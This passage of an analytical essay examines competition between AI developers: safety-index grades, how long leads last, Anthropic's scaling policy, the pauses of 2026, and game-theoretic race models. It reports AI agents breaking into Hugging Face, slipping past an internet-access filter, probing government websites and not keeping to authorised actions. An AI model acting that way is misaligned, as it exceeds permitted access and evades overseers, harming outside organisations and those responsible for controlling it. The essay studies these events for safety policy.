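| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The followers were already well behind in 2025, and xAI and DeepSeek have since lost about half their points while the leaders' scores have hardly changed. The three Chinese developers of open models came fifth, sixth and eighth out of nine, and the French company Mistral, which also releases open models, came last, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so carelessness is not limited to one country.

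The grades partly measure how open companies are about safety. Reviewers relied on public information and on what companies told them, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. A company that takes precautions but doesn't describe them would score badly. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. eWEEK stresses that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

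No company, including the leaders, received an A in any area, and all nine failed on existential threats. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

The index supports the claim that followers have weaker safety practices, while the accidents of 2026 show that the leaders' practices are not strong enough to rely on. The accidents don't show that followers are safer, because followers' agents may have been less capable, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because it searched for them. A follower that never searched would appear to have a clean record. In the comparison with a fast takeoff, the accidents raise *q*, the chance that a single leader causes a catastrophe. A developer that missed warnings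 for several weeks in 2026 would have missed them for most of a two-month takeoff.

In a slower takeoff, followers have the advantage of learning from the leader's accidents before their own systems can cause similar ones. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have abilities like those of its July agents. If the lag of three to seven months holds, this will happen between October 2026 and February 2027, and the developers of those models will already have the published reports.

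That advantage is smaller for open-weight models. The precautions that worked best in OpenAI's later trials were instructions and software around the model, and a developer can't make people use them once it has released the weights. Everyone who runs a copy as an agent then has to contain and monitor it, so many more people could be careless than just the developers.

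## How a lead gives a developer time to be careful

According to premises 4 and 5, close rivals leave a developer less time to be careful, while a single leader would have plenty of time and would use it well.

### Openness and the option to pause

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asks whether developers should publish their source code, algorithms and ideas as they go. If they all did, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the leader. He argues that the leader would then lose two options it might need.

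A developer that lost its lead could no longer pause for safety work without falling behind. Some of that work may have to wait until the rest of the system is finished, because it depends on how the system turned out. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A developer nine months ahead could do it and still lead by three months, while one two months ahead would end up four months behind a rival that skipped it. Work that can start earlier doesn't use up the lead. If four of the six months of work could be done while the system was being built, a two-month lead would be just enough.

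The leader also could not adopt a safety method that made its AI much less effective without losing its lead. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls tenfold every year, running a hundred times slower sets the leader back two years. Needing twice the computing power sets it back three and a half months, and needing 10 per cent more sets it back two weeks. A leader two months ahead could accept only the last of these delays and stay ahead. Bostrom adds that the handicap might be temporary, since the leader could use its remaining time to find a more efficient method or to get others to agree not to build unsafe systems.

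The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to. But only rivals close enough to overtake the leader while it pauses matter. Of the five followers in the earlier example, who trail by 2, 4, 7, 12 and 24 months, only the first two could overtake a leader that stopped for six months. If each of those two has a 20 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 36 per cent. If openness brought all five within six months of the leader, the chance would be 67 per cent.

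Bostrom's argument concerns openness. A slow takeoff gives the leader more occasions to use up its lead, though it does not by itself shorten that lead. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and each new generation of models needs three months of safety work that its rival skips. After three generations the two are level, and the fourth puts the leader behind. In a takeoff short enough to contain only one generation, the leader would use up only a third of its lead. The leader in a slow takeoff therefore has to keep rebuilding its lead or persuade its rivals to do the same safety work.

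Openness has advantages for safety too. Bostrom points out that developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capability and so can fool themselves about it more easily, which means outside researchers may help more with safety than with capability. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good, provided it doesn't give away too much else. Krakovna (2016) similarly suggests in *Clopen AI* that a developer could publish what its AI is meant to optimise without publishing the code that does the optimising. Bostrom still gives more weight to the loss of the option to slow down. The contrary claim that full openness would slow a race depends on formal models, which the next section examines.

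Since 2017 the leading companies have become much more secretive, yet no model since GPT-4 has stayed ahead for nearly as long as it did. Leads might have been even shorter without the secrecy, but competitors can evidently keep up despite it. Secrecy alone would not restore the time to be careful that Bostrom wanted a leader to have.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

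The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes in the lead, but it counts changes between models, and many of these models replaced one from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1 took over from OpenAI's o1-mini, so the company led for more than six months without a break. An OpenAI model also had the top score from Epoch for almost all of the time from April 2025 to June 2026. The main interruption was about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

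However, a company can stay on top for a long time with hardly any lead if it keeps releasing a slightly better model just as a rival catches up. The size of its lead is a better guide to how much time it has to be careful than how long it has been ahead. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses that rate to convert gaps in points into months for the highest-scoring model from each of eight companies at the end of June 2026.

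| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10.6 |

These figures are rough. The confidence intervals are about ten points wide, so the order of closely ranked companies could easily be different. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

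Still, OpenAI clearly had almost no lead over Anthropic. If it had stopped for a six-month programme like Bostrom's and Anthropic had carried on, it would have lost the lead within about a week. If the two had stopped together, they would have had around five months before Google caught up. So each was under pressure mostly from the other, and an agreement between them would have given them most of the time that Bostrom's programme needs. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). If all the American companies had stopped, they would have had about that long before Chinese companies caught up.

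Leads this short also weaken the comparison the whole argument depends on. If a two-month takeoff had begun with OpenAI and Anthropic a week apart, both would have been in it almost from the start, making it a fast takeoff with evenly matched developers. Given the positions of June 2026, a fast takeoff would have one leader only if it lasted just days or if one company pulled ahead first.

### Having slack and using it

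A developer can use the extra time from its lead only if it knows how long the lead is, and public scores may not show this. For example, Epoch's data list an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview but give it no score on the index, so outsiders could not easily tell how Anthropic compared with OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

A cautious developer can use less of its lead when it is unsure how large the lead is. Suppose a developer thinks it is six months ahead, with a standard error of three months. If it pauses for six months, it has an even chance of losing the lead. To be 90 per cent sure of keeping the lead, it can pause for only about two months. A developer that also fears a secret government project may feel that it has no time to spare, even if no such project exists.

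Measuring rivals better would remove a leader's excuse for hurrying only if its lead were substantial. A leader that learned its rival was a week behind might hurry more. This is one reason Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. Openness helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify a race.

A developer that knows it has six spare months may still use them to train a better system and extend its lead, rather than to test the system it has. This can look responsible, because a longer lead would allow a longer pause later. But the developer could use the same reasoning to put off the pause again, and by then the system that needs testing would be more dangerous.

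Developers may also avoid finding out that they need to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes such a problem with Anthropic's earlier safety rules. If the company declared that a model had reached a certain level of danger, it would have to adopt very costly safeguards or even stop, so it had a reason not to declare this. Even a monopolist would have this incentive, since safeguards cost money and delay income. Premise 5 holds only if the leader looks for bad news about its own system and acts on it, and a long lead doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

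### A safety policy that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, reflects its view of competition. In 2024, the company restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

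Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on all developers, so if one stopped to make its models safe while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

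The appendix describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
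| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if it comes with a speedup in AI progress to about twice the earlier rate, and AI doing the research is probably the cause.

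Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay if competitors are close and at least one of them is careless, as in premises 3 and 4. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has ruled out a binding commitment to do so, for the reason given in premise 4. Based on the June 2026 scores, the first promise would not have applied even if Claude Fable 5 had been capable enough, because OpenAI had an equally good model.

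The first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A company that is unsure of its lead can therefore continue. This makes sense if the main danger is that a careless rival gets ahead, but it also means that rivals who hide their progress from each other need not wait. Two developers with identical policies and equally good models could each continue because of the other, although both would have waited if they had no close competitor.

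But if all the leading developers made the second promise and could check one another's safeguards, none would lose its position by being careful. Someone would still have to go first, and the developers would need a way to provide the strong evidence that the promise requires. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

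For premise 4, the policy is evidence that a leading developer believes competition limits how careful it can be, but not that the belief is correct. A company also has commercial reasons to prefer a rule that lets it continue, and any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can give the same justification. The policy modestly supports premise 5, because Anthropic has said in advance that it would use a clear lead for safety. However, Anthropic can revise the policy, and it did so four times between February and July.

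### The pauses of 2026

Developers with close rivals did stop some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The paused part was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and was meant to prepare models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

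Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations after finding intrusions by its own models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

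OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that developers this close together can still stop. Premise 4 is only that rivals leave *less* time for caution, and the pauses fit it fairly well. The two-week pause was less than a third of the median time a model stays on top, and a thirteenth of Bostrom's six months. Several weeks without certain training environments is also much less than a general halt. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have stopped with a year's lead, so the pauses cannot show how much time competition took away.

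Stopping may also have been a smaller sacrifice than usual that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents to deal with, so neither was losing time to a rival that carried on as before. Customers, governments and the companies that had been attacked were watching, and doing nothing might have hurt a developer more than a few weeks' delay. Neither condition would hold for a developer that discovered a danger privately while its rivals saw no reason to stop.

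The events of September are harder to explain with premise 4. OpenAI did not set an end date for its pause, and the incident that the Press Trust of India describes was far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed internal tests, so a developer can sometimes give up a release without first causing an accident outside the company. But OpenAI had not stopped after the warnings of May and June, and by the time of the tests, the summer's accidents had probably made it more willing to act on a bad result.

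It is unclear how much of a competitive disadvantage this restraint created. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading closed model on the index that Raschka used. The pauses may have contributed to its lead, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been almost level in June, before any of the pauses, and the top model usually changes within a couple of months.

### Slowing down together

A developer that pauses loses its position only if others don't pause too. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* therefore relies on coordination in its case for a slow takeoff. The post argues that the leading companies could agree to slow down once a test had revealed dangerous capabilities, and that the time gained might be enough to make the systems safe or to arrange a longer slowdown. One reason it gives for optimism is that most of the leading companies take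 the risks seriously.

Events in the second half of 2026 partly tested that idea. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay.

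Anthropic's choice of what to do alone is consistent with its policy. Using outside evaluators means spending some money and giving up some privacy, but it need not delay a company much, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose its lead. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a few days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns. On the June scores, Meta was about six months behind the leaders, so it could have overtaken them only if they had stopped for longer than that.

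On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as voluntary. These measures might make it harder for a company to ignore warnings like those OpenAI missed in May and June, which would help with premise 5 as well as premise 3. But they don't limit how fast the companies may go.

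An external auditor could still make it easier to agree on a slowdown later, because it could give each company the evidence about its rivals that Anthropic's conditional promises require. But all six signatories are American. If they slowed down together under the accord and Chinese developers did not, the signatories would have roughly seven months, the average gap, before Chinese developers caught up.

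## Formal models of the race between developers

Premise 4, on close rivals, is hard to test against events, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone with fewer developers. In a formal model, a researcher assumes what developers want, works out how they would behave, and then changes their number, their leads or what they know about one another to see how their behavior changes. The results depend on the assumptions, so the most useful results are those that hold across quite different models.

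Most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

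μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution raises its score by at most 1. That is enough to beat any careful rival if capabilities differ by at most 0.5, but often not enough if they differ by up to 5.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

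Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is δ*se*/μ. The cost is an extra chance δ of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to δ/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

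*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. The risk rises because each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, and its own carelessness harms it only if it wins.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

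*s* = Δ/*e*.

The size of the lead and the level of enmity limit how much safety the leader can choose. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that the same lead allows.

This is premise 4 as a formula. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. With μ at 1, going from two teams to five therefore cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and, at an enmity of 1, raises the risk of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

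In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams add danger only through competition and not, as in premise 3, because each of them might fail. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, since the only drawback of precautions is a lower chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assume that a single leader would behave well.

### When more rivals make the race safer

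The number of teams can have the opposite effect if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of

*x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they would otherwise almost certainly lose, while strong teams can afford to be careful.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below a threshold, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The most capable team always wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of this is 9 per cent with two teams and 7.8 per cent with five. In those cases, the winner causes a disaster a third of the time with two teams but only a sixth of the time with five, because the best of five is usually closer to the threshold, where it would take full precautions. The overall risk of disaster is therefore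 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The general formula for the risk is

(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)μⁿ)

if μ is at least 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), and

1 − μ*n* / ((*n* + 1)(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)))

if it is smaller. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, so skill has to matter much more than recklessness. The table gives the risk of disaster in three settings.

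| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that more rivals can help, but for another reason. In his model, every player releases a product and decides how tightly to restrict it. A looser product is more likely to win the market, but if any product is looser than some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the loosest product affects the danger, so a player that is stricter than its rivals reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore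 choose the same level of restriction, which depends only on the most reckless player, the one that would accept the most danger for a better chance of winning.

Let *v* measure this recklessness. A player with a *v* of 0.1 would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for a 10 per cent chance of winning. Let *d* measure how strongly the market favours the strongest product. In Polborn's worked example, where the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of a catastrophe with *N* players is

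1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) · (1 + *v*/*N*)/(*dv*)].

If *d* is 3 and *v* is 0.1, this gives 6.7 per cent for two players (the worst case), 4.5 per cent for five and 2.6 per cent for ten. With many rivals, a player is less likely to win the market by making its product slightly looser, but a catastrophe is nearly as bad for it as with few rivals.

But a larger group is more likely to include somebody reckless. If one of the five has a *v* of 1, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 4.5 to 29 per cent, even if the other four are as cautious as before. Even a *v* of 0.15 for that one player is enough to cancel the benefit of having five players instead of two. Polborn's result also depends on everybody facing the same limit. If each product could fail in its own way, every new player would add another chance of catastrophe. His formula describes only the safest equilibrium, since it is always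 also an equilibrium for everyone to drop all restrictions.

A later paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), suggests the opposite. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

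Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the firm that achieves AGI can expect a net loss. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to the winner and a catastrophe means a loss of 1 for every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, the winner can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If more competition raises that chance to 60 per cent, the winner can expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −0.6, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the school where two of the economists work, suggests that this could explain why heads of AI companies warn about the danger and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions.

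Extra money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the same critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm then has enough resources for both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan adds a race between labs to the takeoff path used to count followers. Each lab puts a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in a slower takeoff labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability. A loss of control at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival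 to it by 2.5.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means a chance of about 11 per cent. The question for a lab is how much hazard one more month of delay must remove to be worth it. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all the labs, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate *r* at which the labs discount future income. A racing lab demands

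*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of what the labs could gain. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term is there because a lab that waits is less likely to win the prize. With three labs, the two terms come to about 0.75 and 7.5, so a racing lab demands 33 times as much as the common rule. The table shows where this leads.

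| | Computing power for making models more capable | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75 per cent risk with three racing labs is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The model produces only the differences between the rows, and these depend on the starting figure. If the risk with three racing labs is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

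Gan also assumes that adding a lab does not add danger if all labs keep the same pace. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one lab to five.

Requiring more safety research would lower the risk, but labs would respond to the lower risk by going faster. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also moved at a common pace, it would fall to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which covers audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

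### Holding back alone or together

In Gan's model, a single lab that holds back does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others lower their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that can convincingly commit to caution causes its competitors to slow down too.

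Gan finds that when one of several equal labs slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is large compared with what else each lab has at stake, but speed up if it is small. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times each lab's other stake. A company cannot easily know which case it is in, so the possibility that rivals will slow too is a weak reason for it to pause alone.

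In Gan's model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would have to weigh all the extra danger against all the time saved. This result is compatible with Bostrom's argument that openness takes away the leader's option to pause. Bostrom was thinking of a rival that skips precautions and overtakes the leader, which can't happen if every advance is shared instantly.

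That condition is very hard to meet. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late, that they would keep some research private and that foreign rivals could read what they did publish. The labs would also have to agree about the danger. If one of three labs saw no danger and put 95 per cent of its computing power into capability, the shared frontier would advance as if all three were putting in about 32 per cent. The model covers only loss of control, so it leaves out how published discoveries would help people who want to misuse AI.

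Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that two firms might pace themselves, meaning go no faster than safety research, without any rule requiring it, even if they care only about profit. In their model, each firm can see the other's progress and can change its own speed at any moment, from a complete stop (0) to top speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

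A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate *b*. Profits grow at *a* − *b* if both firms race, and at *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace, in which case there is no danger. In the simplest case, disasters occur at a constant rate λ while a firm is ahead of safety research, and the outcome depends on how λ compares with two limits.

| Disaster rate | Outcome |
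|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Both race, because racing adds more growth than the danger takes away |
| Between the limits | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is |

The upper limit comes from the case where a firm leads a rival that never slows down. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a* and avoids the danger λ. With *a* at 2, *b* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90 per cent of top speed (*g* = 0.9), the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would become possible at a much lower level of danger.

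Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, and the threat of a race can keep them pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, but if either one races, both race forever after. A greater shared danger makes this arrangement easier to sustain, contrary to the usual worry that a dangerous technology will bring a reckless race.

However, the firms have to agree on how great the danger is. If λ is really 0.8 in the example but one firm believes it is 0.4, that firm will race. With more developers, at least one is more likely to be that optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their result supports an arrangement between OpenAI and Anthropic better than one among a dozen companies.

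Rivalry can even make a firm hold back too much. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each launch a product now or test it first and launch later. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, while testing gives less certain evidence. Because the products are similar, each firm can also learn something about its own product's safety from the other's launch. The firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market.

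If the products are probably safe, both firms may launch too early because neither wants to lose the market. If the danger is higher, each would rather let the other go first and learn from what happens. If it is higher still, neither launches. In some cases a firm launches early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

When Choi and colleagues say that firms wait too long, they mean longer than would maximize the firms' combined profit. If a catastrophe would do great harm to society, everyone else is usually better off if neither firm launches early. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. A firm cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and withdrawing a product does not help if its first failure is a catastrophe.

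### Knowing how rivals are doing

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race in which no team knows any capability, even its own, is never more dangerous than one in which teams have some of that information. With two teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, ignorance lowers the risk from 42 per cent to zero. But secrecy between teams can be worse than openness. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability run a 78 per cent risk, compared with 67 per cent if each also knows the other's.

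Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They assume that a firm's rival can see a new model only when the firm releases it, after some delay. The firm can then race in secret during that delay and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With *a* at 2, *b* at 1, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay at which pacing lasts is about 0.6 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6, where a unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

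The two models give different results because firms use information differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. A team that learns it has a close rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, and nobody can punish it for making that cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep responding to each other. A firm that can see its rival has broken away can respond by racing, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from breaking away.

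Information about rivals is therefore more dangerous in a last sprint than in a long race where developers can still respond. A slow takeoff has an advantage here because it leaves more time to notice and respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by reporting on models before release, a step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in September 2026.

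Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the single choice but add luck. In their version, the chance that a state beats its one rival depends on how far its score is ahead and on a number *m*:

1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 20, it gives 98 per cent. Learning about a rival can reveal either a large gap, which makes both sides relax, or a small one, which makes both cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless small leads are decisive. Compared with a race in which states know only their own capability, one with full information is therefore usually safer. The warning by Armstrong and colleagues against this kind of information depends heavily on their assumption that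 the highest score always wins.

Luck also makes the trailing state's behaviour more important, because that state may still win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, study how the gap between two states affects the risks they take. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. A state that fears defeat may take more risks the further it falls behind, while one that can tolerate defeat may give up.

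### Race games with people and language models

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Experiments can test whether people do so in a simple race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a game designed by Domingos and Han, in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moves a player forward by 1.5, compared with 1 for a safe choice, and also earns more in that round.

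The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average game lasts nine. The player who has got further wins a prize of 100, and tied players share it. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who makes the same choice in every round earns the following amounts on average.

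| Maximum chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

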